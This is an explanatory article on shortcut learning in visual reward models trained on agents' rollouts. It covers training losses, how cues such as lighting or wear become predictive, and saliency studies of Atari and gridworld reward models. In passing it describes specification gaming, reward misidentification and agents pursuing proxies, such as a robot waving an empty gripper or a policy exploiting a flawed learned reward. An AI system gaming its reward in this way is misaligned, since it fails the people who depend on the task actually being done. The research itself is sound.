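# Shortcut learning in visual reward models trained on an agent's own rollouts

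## What is a visual reward model, and how does it learn from an agent's rollouts?

A visual reward model is a neural network that takes images or video of an agent performing a task and scores how well it is doing. The agent might be a robot arm, a simulated walking machine or a program that plays a video game. A training algorithm uses the score as a reward and adjusts the agent to increase it. Shortcut learning happens when the network learns to score a visible feature that happened to accompany success in its training recordings, such as a colour or a lighting condition, instead of success itself.

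Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. The policy is the part of the agent that chooses actions. A rollout is one recorded run of the policy, which for a visual reward model means a sequence of images. Training changes the policy many thousands of times, and engineers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. If a robot is learning to lift a block, an early checkpoint will mostly produce rollouts in which the gripper misses the block. Training adjusts the policy to increase a number called the reward, which should track the task outcome, in this case whether the block left the table.

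Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, write a reward model for robots as a function $R_\theta(o_{1:T};c)\rightarrow r_{1:T}$. Camera images $o_1$ to $o_T$ and a written instruction $c$ go in, and one score per image comes out; $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Training a policy $\pi_\phi$, with weights $\phi$, then means solving

$$\phi^*=\arg\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{o_{1:T}\sim P(\cdot\mid o_0,\pi_\phi)}\big[R_\theta(o_{1:T};c)\big]$$

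The objective is to find the policy whose rollouts, starting from a first image $o_0$, get the highest average score. The policy's weights are not an input to the reward model, so they affect the score only by changing which image sequences are scored.

Many games don't need a learned reward, because a programmer can write one in a line of code (one point whenever the player scores). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks where this is difficult. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear how anyone would write "clean" as a function of pixels. But people can recognise a clean table, so they judge a modest number of recordings, engineers fit a network to the judgements, and the network scores everything else. In the paper's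 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

### Four ways to train one

The main training schemes differ in the label, meaning the answer that the network has to reproduce.

The simplest label is the true reward itself. Games and simulators already compute one, so a researcher can record rollouts together with the reward at each step and train the network to predict that number from the pixels, usually by making the squared error small:

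$$L_{\text{regression}}=\sum_t\big(R_\theta(o_t)-r_t\big)^2$$

Training a model to predict a reward that already exists has no engineering use, but it is valuable as an experiment because the researcher can check every prediction against the truth. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, used regression on the rollouts of an expert policy in small gridworlds and in Atari games, where the network saw the last four frames as 84 by 84 pixel greyscale images. They note that one would expect such labels to produce more faithful rewards than noisy human labels. Since no human labels the data, annotator error can't explain a shortcut learned this way.

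When no true reward exists, people can compare. Christiano and colleagues found that humans give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, so they showed people two clips of one to two seconds each and asked which was better. The formula that turns such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, every item has a hidden strength $p$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ lets $r$ be any number, positive or negative. For a clip, $r$ is the sum of the predicted rewards over its frames, which for a model that looks only at images gives

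$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^1_t)+\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^2_t)}$$

where $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two clips and $\hat r$ is the reward model. The loss is the cross-entropy between this probability and the human's choice:

$$L_{\text{preference}}=-\sum\big[m\log\hat P+(1-m)\log(1-\hat P)\big]$$

Here $\hat P$ is short for the probability above, that the first clip wins, and $m$ is 1 if the human preferred the first clip, 0 if they preferred the second and ½ for a tie. Suppose the model's totals for two clips are 3 and 1. Only the difference matters, and a difference of 2 gives the first clip an 88% chance of being preferred. The loss is about 0.13 if the human chose the first clip and about 2.13 if they chose the second. In the second case, training pushes the two totals towards each other. This procedure doesn't fix the zero point of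 the reward, and engineers treat the scale as arbitrary too. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes resetting the model's output every 100,000 agent steps to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05.

A third kind of label is a single bit: the run succeeded or it did not. The network puts out a probability $p$ of success, and with $y=1$ for success and $y=0$ for failure the loss is again a cross-entropy:

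$$L_{\text{success}}=-\big[y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\big]$$

The main work is deciding which $y$ to give each image. *WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a method that trains robot policies inside a video generator, uses the last clip of each successful run as a positive example. It uses an equal number of negatives, drawn from earlier clips of successful runs and from any part of failed runs. The trained classifier slides along a whole run and counts it as a success if any clip scores above a threshold, so one misleading clip is enough to make a failed run count as a success.

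Success classifiers give no credit for getting halfway. Progress labels do. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, train a network on videos of successful demonstrations, and the label for frame $t$ of a video with $T$ frames is just $t/T$, so that frame 30 of 120 gets 0.25:

$$L_{\text{progress}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(R_\theta(o_{1:t},z)-\frac{t}{T}\Big)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_\theta(o^{\text{other}}_{1:t},z)^2$$

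The second sum pairs the instruction $z$ with a video of some unrelated task and trains the network to output zero. Nobody has to label frames by hand, but the scheme assumes that elapsed time is a fair stand-in for progress. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that real progress comes in jumps and plateaus and sometimes goes backwards. ReWiND deals with some of this by reversing part of a video, so that a gripper closing on a cup turns into one letting go, and by making the target fall over the reversed stretch. It also prevents a small shortcut. Its network, a transformer, would normally receive a marker for the position of each frame and could "cheat" by reading off $t$ from the markers without using the image, so ReWiND marks only the first frame.

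Current systems mix these schemes. The model in *Robometer* (2026), for example, predicts progress and success for every frame and, given two videos, also predicts which one shows the task done better. Other methods use no task labels. They train a discriminator, a network that learns to tell expert recordings from the agent's, and use its output as the reward.

### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fail on data from a different one. In its toy example, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by position, so it did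 well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the positions were random. Shape and position fitted the training pictures equally well, so the training data gave no indication of which one the experimenters intended the network to use.

A more formal version comes from Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, who study robot policies that follow the scenery instead of the spoken or written instruction. Their definition carries over to reward models if the label takes the place of the instruction. Split the image into two parts, $X=(U,Z)$. $U$ is the information that settles the task outcome, such as where the block is. $Z$ is a cue, a visible property with no bearing on the outcome. Call the label $Y$. A shortcut becomes possible when

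$$I_{\text{train}}(Y;Z)>0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a quantity that is zero exactly when knowing $Z$ is no help in guessing $Y$. The intended reward model computes its score from $U$. A shortcut model lets $Z$ stand in for it, wholly or in part. To see which one training has produced, cross the pairs: show the model a success with the cue that used to go with failure, and a failure with the cue that used to go with success.

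In an invented example, a robot practises lifting a block for several weeks, and its pale rubber finger pads darken with wear. Someone collects 1,000 rollouts to train a success classifier. The robot succeeds in 10% of the 500 early rollouts, when the pads are pale, and in 90% of the 500 late ones, when they are dark. A classifier that uses only pad colour can therefore be right on 900 of the 1,000 rollouts. It will also be right on about 90% of unseen rollouts from the same mixture, so held-out accuracy won't reveal the problem. The mutual information between pad colour and success is 0.53 bits, out of a possible 1 bit. If a technician then fits new pale pads, the classifier will mark the robot's successes as failures.

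Dark pads are correlated with success because practice both darkened the pads and improved the policy, not because dark pads are better at lifting blocks. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) identify shared causes and biases in how people collect data as ways for such nuisance variables to become correlated with the features that matter. In the example, the correlation exists only because someone pooled early and late rollouts. Within either group, the pads are all one colour, so their colour carries no information about success.

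Some learned rewards are wrong even without a cue of this kind. Tien and colleagues trained a reward for a feeding robot on numerical measurements rather than images. In nearly all the training runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, and the learned reward rose as the signed difference in position fell, when it should have risen as the distance fell. The reward was therefore even higher when the spoon moved behind the patient's head. The spoon's position matters for feeding, but the model learned the wrong relation between position and reward, which is a different mistake from relying on the spoon's colour.

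### What is different about rollouts

An agent's rollouts change as it learns, whereas a collection of cow photographs stays the same while a classifier trains on it. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, three processes run at once: the policy produces rollouts and trains on the predicted reward, people compare clips from those rollouts, and the reward model trains on the comparisons. The policy therefore determines which images people can label, and the reward model shapes the policy in turn. Any correlation between a cue and the outcome results partly from the agent's own behavior and can change from one checkpoint to the next.

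In one of their experiments, they gathered all the comparisons at the beginning of training. The resulting reward models captured only part of the true reward, which they attributed to "nonstationarity of the occupancy distribution", meaning that the mix of situations the agent gets into keeps changing. In the game Pong, some of the agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical volleys. This is evidence about stale data in general, as the experiment did not look for visual cues. To avoid the problem, they kept asking people to compare new clips throughout training and, for Atari, trained on only the latest 3,000 labels.

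*World-VLA-Loop* (2026), a more recent robotics paper, also retrains its model on rollouts from each improved policy, because the policy's behaviour shifts. The model predicts both the coming video frames and a success-or-failure reward. After two rounds, success on a real robot had risen by 36.7% on one task and 26.6% on another, though these gains come from the whole procedure and can't be credited to the reward prediction. New rollouts correct a reward model that has only seen a clumsy agent, but they also create the pool of old and new recordings in which worn finger pads predict success, a shortcut the model could learn.

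Many reward models are not trained on the agent's own rollouts. Michaud and colleagues used an expert's rollouts, and ReWiND used demonstrations. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned their video generator on the policy's own rollouts but describe the reward model's data only as real trajectories. A shortcut in one of these models is evidence about learning rewards from pixels, but weaker evidence about the feedback loop between an agent and a reward model trained on its rollouts.

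### Three failures that look alike

Suppose a robot that should lift blocks instead waves its empty gripper around, smoothly and every time. The fault could be in at least three places.

The designer may have written a bad reward. If the code rewards the height of the gripper, an agent can get the full reward by holding an empty gripper high. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) calls this specification gaming, meaning that the specification has a flaw the designer did not foresee.

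The reward network may also have learned the wrong thing. Tien and colleagues use the term reward misidentification for cases where a learned reward has a low test error, but a policy trained on it scores poorly under the true reward. A shortcut in a visual reward model can cause this. Their clearest case, which again uses numerical inputs, is a simulated arm that should reach a target. The learned reward ranked 96.6% of unseen pairs of runs correctly, but a policy trained on it reached the target in 10% of runs, compared with 83% for a policy trained on the true reward.

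The remaining possibility is that the reward was right throughout and the policy generalised badly. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game whose only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure.

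You can tell these apart by the score that the bad rollout received. In CoinRun, an agent gets no reward for running past the coin, so the reward is correct and the error is in the policy. With the reaching arm, the learned reward gave the failing policy 45.0 on average and the good policy 3.4, while the true reward gave them −42.7 and −5.6. The learning algorithm worked in that case, and the error was in the reward model. A flawed hand-written reward also gives the bad rollout a high score, but anyone can read its code to see why.

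An agent's behaviour alone can't tell us whether its reward was wrong, even when the agent clearly follows colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, even though its reward had been correct throughout training.

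## Why would a reward model learn a colour or texture instead of the task outcome?

The images of worn finger pads also show the block, so a classifier that relies on pad colour ignores better evidence in the same image. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains this kind of behaviour using two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature alone indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. Pad colour is predictive because it gives the right label for 90% of the rollouts, and available because a network can read it from a few dark or pale pixels. Whether the block has left the table is less available, because a network has to find the block and the table and compare their positions.

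### How rollouts make a cue predictive

Wear on the finger pads is only one of the visual changes that can happen while the policy improves. Someone may also replace a lamp, bump a camera or fit a new gripper between two checkpoints. Later rollouts succeed more often, so in a pool of old and new rollouts the new lamp will predict success. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, describes two methods that keep adding data to a success classifier's training pool. Users of HIL-SERL, in which a person corrects the robot while it learns, add examples to fix the classifier's errors. VICE keeps retraining its classifier, using states that the policy visits as negatives. As the policy improves, these negatives look more like real successes, so the classifier relies more on incidental cues such as lighting to separate them.

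Rollouts also differ between checkpoints when nobody changes the room. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) trained success classifiers on a robot policy's own rollouts, which they describe as typically broad at the start of training and narrower later. Because they worried that a classifier would overfit to one checkpoint, they trained each classifier on a single checkpoint's rollouts and kept the one with the lowest loss on rollouts from the last checkpoint. Their classifiers received measurements of the robot's body and no images, so this isn't evidence about colour or light. But this method should also help against a lamp cue, for the same reason that pad colour was no help within the early or the late group.

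Some visual cues change regardless of what the agent does, and a reward model can learn to use them to predict success or failure. *DayDreamer* (2022) trained a physical robot arm near large windows, working after sundown to keep the light constant. At sunrise the arm's performance dropped, and it took about five hours to recover and then do better than before. A success classifier trained on recordings from that night and the early morning could have learned to associate sunlight with failure, though a few more hours of recordings might have led it to associate sunlight with success.

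A change in the room can affect a reward model only if it changes the camera images. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) cut the light around a small robot arm to about one eleventh and found that the recorded images were barely darker, so a lux meter reading can overstate how much a lighting cue changes the images. Other changes do alter the images. In *RoHIL*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) note that one HIL-SERL session records only one lighting condition, and they tested HIL-SERL policies under different lamps and window light. At 60% on their scale of lighting change, the policies succeeded in only 13% to 50% of runs, depending on the task. This shows that light can mislead the image network inside a robot policy, but not that a success classifier had learned light as a cue.

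The scene can also predict the label if some scenes contain mostly successes and others mostly failures. *CUPID* (2025), a study of how to select training data for robots, reports a case with a real bookshelf. The robot had to pull out a book horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top of it. The demonstrations usually paired a white background with the horizontal pull, so the policy often pulled horizontally in front of a white background even when a second book lay on top, and the second book fell. The researchers also trained a success classifier on the policy's own rollouts, using the method of Chen and colleagues. Indirect evidence suggests that the classifier associated failure with the stacked book and not the white background. The background was white in every rollout and only the books varied, so the classifier could hardly have learned otherwise. A reward model with the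 same fault would give a low score to a robot that had handled the stacked book perfectly.

### Datasets in pieces

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied the same problem in much larger datasets. They tested policies, not reward models, but their mathematical argument is about the data, so it applies to any network that learns from such data.

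Large robot datasets such as Open X-Embodiment combine recordings from many projects. Each project filmed few scenes and tasks, and their scenes hardly overlap, which Xing and colleagues call fragmentation. They told three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator. All three kept reaching for a can of Coke instead, a task that occurs only in a different part of the dataset.

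To see how fragmentation creates a cue, let $u$ be what matters for the task and $v$ something irrelevant, such as the camera's viewpoint. Inside each sub-dataset the two are independent. Now pool two equally large sub-datasets that share no values of $u$ and no values of $v$. Seeing $v$ tells you which sub-dataset a recording came from. That is worth exactly one bit of information about $u$, and $v$ has nothing more to offer. The entropy of each variable, $H$, is one bit for the choice of sub-dataset plus the average entropy inside the two. Xing and colleagues divide the mutual information by the average of the two entropies, which gives

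$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ adds up the entropies of $u$ and $v$ inside both sub-datasets. With one viewpoint and one task in each, $C=0$ and the ratio is 1. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, $C=8$ and the ratio falls to a third. But the mutual information is still one bit. More variety inside each sub-dataset makes the shortcut harder to learn, since the network now has to sort eight viewpoints and not two, but the viewpoint still identifies the sub-dataset with certainty.

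Overlap between the sub-datasets reduces the information, and Xing and colleagues derive an upper bound that falls to zero once the sub-datasets share all their values. For rollouts, those values must also occur in the same proportions in each set. Suppose 90% of one checkpoint's rollouts succeed and 90% have the new lamp, while both figures are 10% for another checkpoint. Both sets then contain both lamps and both outcomes, but the lamp still predicts the outcome correctly in 82% of the pooled rollouts.

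Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. In a simulator, they trained policies on data that tied object positions to viewpoints, then tested them on swapped pairs. Widening the range of viewpoints within each sub-dataset, or moving the two ranges closer together, made three policies rely less on viewpoint. But when they raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, one policy's success rate on swapped pairs dropped to zero. On a real arm, they fine-tuned a policy on two objects, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and it succeeded in 20% of the swapped tests. After they added a third object filmed from both viewpoints, it succeeded in 75%, and the shortcut behaviour disappeared. The equivalent for a reward model would be recordings of both success and failure under each lamp and in each scene.

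### The best prediction uses the cue

A small calculation shows why a reward model can learn a shortcut even when training works correctly, and why more data or a better optimiser would not fix it.

Take 1,000 early rollouts, of which 10% succeed, and 1,000 late ones, of which 90% succeed. A new lamp lights all the late ones and none of the early ones. The network can see the lamp, and it can also see the block, though imperfectly: it reads the outcome correctly 85% of the time. Its reading errors have nothing to do with the lamp once the outcome is given. The 2,000 rollouts then divide like this:

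| Lamp | Network's reading of the outcome | Successes | Failures | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New (late) | success | 765 | 15 | 0.98 |
| New (late) | failure | 135 | 85 | 0.61 |
| Old (early) | success | 85 | 135 | 0.39 |
| Old (early) | failure | 15 | 765 | 0.02 |

In the second row, 135 of the 220 late rollouts that look like failures to the network are successes that it misread. Late successes are so common that even a small share of misreadings outnumbers the real failures. The best score for any rollout in this row is therefore 0.61, including late failures that the network reads correctly.

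Bayes' rule gives the same numbers. Half of all the rollouts succeed, so the log-odds of success start at zero, and each piece of evidence adds or subtracts a fixed amount:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{success})}{P(\text{failure})}=\pm\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}\;\pm\;\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15}\approx\pm2.20\pm1.73$$

The first term is positive under the new lamp, and the second is positive when the network classifies the outcome as a success. When that classification is correct, a late success, under the new lamp, scores 0.98 and a late failure 0.61, while an early success, under the old lamp, scores 0.39 and an early failure 0.02. The lamp affects the score more than the outcome does, so a failure under the new lamp scores higher than a success under the old one.

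Success classifiers minimise cross-entropy, which is lowest when the network's output equals the actual share of successes among rollouts it cannot distinguish. These four scores are those shares, and they give an average loss of 0.22, compared with 0.33 for a network that uses only the lamp and 0.42 for one that uses only its reading of the block. A perfect optimiser with unlimited rollouts from this mixture would reach the same scores.

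If the engineer counts any score above 0.5 as a success, every late rollout counts as a success and every early one as a failure, whatever happened to the block. On unseen rollouts from the same mixture, this is right 90% of the time, compared with 85% for a network that judges only the block. If the new lamp were instead used for half of the successes and half of the failures, the lamp-based network's accuracy would drop to 50%, while the other's would stay at 85%. A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. *PAKT* (2026), a method for training robots on assembly tasks, gives a reward only when its classifier's output exceeds 0.85. With that threshold in the example, no rollout under the old lamp could earn a reward. *CriticHack* (2026) argues that how much this distorts the policy depends on which outcomes score higher than the ones they compete with.

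More accurate detection of the outcome would help. If the network detected the outcome correctly 99% of the time, it would score a late failure at 0.08 and an early success at 0.92. The lamp would have the same weight in log-odds as before, but the detected outcome would outweigh it.

In general, the model's verdict follows whichever source is more reliable, so a gradual change in the cue's reliability can produce a sudden change in behaviour. If the model reads the outcome correctly 85% of the time, a lamp that is right 90% of the time decides every verdict, and one that is right 80% of the time decides none. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found a similar pattern in language agents that had learned to use a search tool whenever a certain cue appeared in the prompt. The habit was clear when at least 80% of the training examples with the cue called for the tool, and it largely vanished at 70%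 and below. The same difference in reliability might explain this result, but the study doesn't establish whether the threshold holds for other cues, and it involved no images.

The fixed 85% is a simplification. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) studies how a policy, as it learns, changes which situations a success monitor has to judge. The remaining failures may be hard-to-see near misses. If the network identified the outcome correctly in only 60% of late rollouts, a late failure would score 0.86 even when the network had classified it correctly.

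### Networks use easy cues more than they should

In the calculation, the lamp got exactly the weight that the data justify. Hermann and colleagues also recognise that the best classifier may use a shortcut to some degree, so they measured how far real networks go beyond it. They call the excess shortcut bias:

$$\text{bias}=\text{reliance}_{\text{model}}-\text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

Reliance runs from −1, for a classifier that follows only the core feature, to +1, for one that follows only the shortcut.

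To vary predictivity and availability separately, they generated artificial data. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, a shortcut $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$, drawn from a bell curve whose centre depends on the label:

$$\begin{bmatrix}z_s\\z_c\end{bmatrix}\Big|\,y\;\sim\;\mathcal N\left(\begin{bmatrix}y\mu_s\\y\mu_c\end{bmatrix},\begin{bmatrix}1&\sigma_{sc}\\\sigma_{sc}&1\end{bmatrix}\right)$$

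The covariance $\sigma_{sc}$ lets the two features vary together. The predictivity of a feature is the probability that its sign matches the label, so a $\mu$ of 1.28 gives 90%. The network never sees the two numbers themselves. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

$$x=\alpha_s w_s z_s+\alpha_c w_c z_c$$

in which $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set how strongly each feature shows up. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut louder without making it any more informative. A second way to change availability is to pass a feature through layers of random nonlinear functions, which a network then has to undo.

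In these experiments, the core feature was always 90% predictive. When the shortcut was equally predictive, networks relied on whichever feature had the stronger signal. When the shortcut's signal was strong enough, networks relied on it even though it was less predictive. With a shortcut that was 85% predictive and had a signal 64 times as strong as the core feature's, deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut. Passing the core feature through more nonlinear layers had a similar effect. Linear models showed little bias.

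Hermann and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. For a simplified two-layer network with ReLU units, a common kind of nonlinearity, they show that the network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

$$a_1^2\mu_1^2>a_2^2\mu_2^2$$

where $a$ is the feature's amplification. A feature with half the $\mu$ therefore wins if it is more than twice as loud. The proof approximates the network and assumes tightly clustered data, so the exact exchange rate may not hold elsewhere.

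In images, size is a simple counterpart to loudness. The researchers drew pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to classify them. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network relied too much on the circle, even when its colour was less predictive than the square's.

They then used photographs of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. The bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and they varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, the networks made many more mistakes on birds in front of the wrong background, far more than an optimal classifier would. Next, they varied the background's availability while keeping its predictivity fixed. Networks relied more on the bird when they enlarged it, cut patches out of the background,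 turned the background grey, blurred away its fine detail or covered it with noise. Colour, size and fine texture all help make a background easy for a network to use.

In a robot's camera image, a new lamp may change almost every pixel, while the gap between a block and a table might take up a few dozen. By pixel count, the lamp has a huge advantage as a cue, which pretraining may reduce but probably doesn't remove. *PAKT*'s success classifiers use a pretrained image network with frozen weights and train only the layers on top. Hermann and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with a larger frozen network. Pretraining helped, but changes to the background still affected how much the classifier relied on it. This evidence comes from still images with fixed labels, not from reward models.

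### Does early training fix the rule?

Networks also tend to learn easy features first. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks to sort coloured handwritten digits into two classes. The networks quickly learned to use colour, and came to rely mainly on the digit only later.

Learning one cue early can slow the learning of others. *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* (2025) describes spurious cues as an easy signal that can speed up learning but also suppress the gradients for more informative features. In the lamp example, the size of each correction in training depends on the gap between the network's output and the label. At the start, the network outputs 0.5 for every rollout, so the gap is always 0.5. Once it has learned the lamp, the gap is 0.1 for the 90% of rollouts that the lamp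 gets right and 0.9 for the rest, which averages 0.18. The push towards using the block has therefore fallen by 64%. A long enough training run still reaches the four scores above, but a network whose training stops early will rely on the lamp even more than one that reaches those scores.

Noise can strengthen or weaken a shortcut. Li and colleagues added random noise to the whole image and found a stronger colour shortcut, presumably because noise damages the outline of a digit more than its colour. Hermann and colleagues added noise only to the background, which weakened the background cue. A grainy camera is more like the first case because its noise covers the whole image.

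If networks learn easy cues first, keeping a cue unreliable early in training might prevent a shortcut. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They laid artificial textures over small photographs of ten kinds of object and varied the cue's precision, meaning how often the texture matched the object's class. Then they showed the networks images in which the texture matched a different class from the object's.

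Park and colleagues found that training networks first on images with uninformative textures didn't stop them from learning to follow texture later. Networks trained with textures that matched the class 10% of the time, which is chance level for ten classes, initially followed texture on 7% of the conflicting images. Those trained with 75% matching followed it on 75%. All the networks were then trained further on images in which texture was a strong cue. After one pass through this data, the networks that had started with 10% matching followed texture on 83% of the conflicting images, and after 48 passes they followed it on all of them. The early training had a more lasting effect in some simpler tasks. In one with four shapes and four textures, a small network that saw random textures first still got 81% of the conflicting images right at the end of training, compared with 6% for ordinary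 training.

Degrading the training images does not have the same effect as making the texture an unreliable cue. In a version of the photograph test with frozen pretrained networks, classifiers trained on degraded images whose textures always matched the label got 6% of images with conflicting textures right. Classifiers trained on clear images whose textures matched the label only at chance got 57% right.

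Suppose a reward model trains first on early rollouts, all under the old lamp, and later on a pool of early and late ones. The lamp can't help it predict the outcome in the first training set, so it has to learn something else. The photograph experiment suggests that this wouldn't protect it for long once the late rollouts arrive. The protection might be even weaker than in the experiment, because the networks with the clean start trained on many textures, none of which helped, whereas a reward model that has only seen one lamp has had no chance to learn that lamps don't matter. However, a lamp that is right 90% of the time is a weaker cue than a perfect one, and Park and colleagues tested image classifiers, not reward models.

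The opposite order matters just as much for rollouts, because a reward model may learn the lamp rule from an early pool and then keep training on newer data. If the newer rollouts all have the new lamp, they can't correct the rule, since a lamp that never changes adds the same amount to every score. Rollouts with both lamps and both outcomes might correct it, but Park and colleagues always put the strong cue last, so their experiments don't show whether or how fast that would happen.

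## What do reward models trained on game rollouts look at?

Michaud and colleagues ran the most direct early test of what a visual reward model relies on. They trained networks on an expert policy's rollouts to predict the true reward, then examined which parts of the image affected the prediction. Games suit such tests partly because researchers can edit the screen.

### Three ways to inspect a reward model

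Gradient saliency measures how much the model's score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter or darker. For a pixel with brightness $x_i$, it is

$$g_i=\left|\frac{\partial R}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Plotting each $g_i$ at its pixel's position gives a map of the pixels that matter. Without the absolute value, the gradient also shows the direction of the effect. Tien and colleagues applied this signed gradient to their feeding robot's numerical inputs, where a correct reward's gradient would have changed sign as the arm passed behind the patient's head.

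In most games, an object covers many pixels and no single one of them matters much. An occlusion map therefore changes a whole patch at a time. Michaud and colleagues used the version that Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, developed for studying policies. The researcher blurs a small patch around position $(i,j)$, runs the network again, records how far the output moves, and repeats this across the image:

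$$S_{ij}=\big|R(x)-R(x^{\text{blur}}_{ij})\big|$$

Blurring hides exactly where an object is, so a high value means that the model's score depends on that information.

A counterfactual input is an image that a researcher makes by hand, such as a game screen with one object removed. These images take longer to make than maps, but a researcher can test a specific guess by making one that the guessed rule and the intended rule would score differently. Michaud and colleagues used maps to form guesses and counterfactual inputs to check them.

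### A reward for not seeing the goal

The first environment was an 11 by 11 grid of greyscale squares. A goal block appeared at random in the top left or bottom right corner, and the agent received a reward of 1 for moving onto it and 0 otherwise. The reward model received an image from before each move and one from after it. It needed both to apply the true rule, because the agent hides the goal block when it reaches it. The first image shows where the goal is, and the second shows whether the agent is there.

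Gradient saliency showed that the model relied almost entirely on the second image, so it could not be using the true rule. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned to output 0 if a goal block was visible in the second image and 1 if none was. In the training rollouts, both rules always gave the same answer, since a goal block could disappear only when the agent covered it. To separate them, the researchers made three transitions that never occur in the game:

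| Edited transition | True reward | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, and the agent reaches one | 1 | close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks | 1 | a large negative number |

The first two results fit the guessed rule, but the third is below 0, which the rule never gives. The network seems to have learned to subtract an amount for each visible block, which in training would have given the same results as checking whether any block was visible.

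They then tested the model in a new environment with a goal block in each corner. The true reward was 1 when the agent reached a goal and 0 otherwise, but the model's output was about 0 at a goal and slightly negative everywhere else. Even so, policies trained on the model's output got almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward.

Some arithmetic helps explain this. Suppose that "slightly negative" means −0.1. The learned reward is then

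$$R_{\text{learned}}=0.1\,R_{\text{true}}-0.1$$

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. Subtracting the same amount at every step doesn't change it either if all episodes have the same length. If episodes end at the goal, the subtraction only favors reaching it sooner. The model got every reward wrong but still gave the highest one for reaching a goal. Michaud and colleagues describe how it would fail if the environment included an object that removes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it. An agent following the learned reward would go to that object and earn no true reward.

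### The score display in Seaquest

In the Atari experiments, the label was 1 whenever the player scored a point. Occlusion maps showed that in Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, the model relied most consistently on the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine shooting game, it relied most on the score display.

Both games display a score, but they update it at different times. In Seaquest, the score changes in the same observation that the model has to label, so the model can detect that some pixels in the display have changed without reading the digits. In Breakout, the display changes one time step later, so it still shows the old score when the model has to predict the point. The display is probably about equally easy for a network to detect in both games, so the results likely differ because it is more predictive of reward in Seaquest.

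Michaud and colleagues checked this by removing the display and rerunning the same models. The Breakout model still output 0 and 1 at the right times, while the Seaquest model's output became much noisier. A heat map alone could have been misleading. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies agents and not reward models, found that some saliency methods put far more weight on the agent's score display than others did, possibly because the less precise methods assign importance to the display when the agent is merely close to it.

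A model that predicts reward doesn't always rely on a visible score. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent trained to predict both its immediate reward and the Q-value, an estimate of total future reward. In one example, the agent had just filled a hole. The heat map for the Q-value wrongly highlighted the scoreboard, while the heat map for the reward highlighted the agent's body and part of the ground, which were relevant but imprecise areas. One example can't show how common this is.

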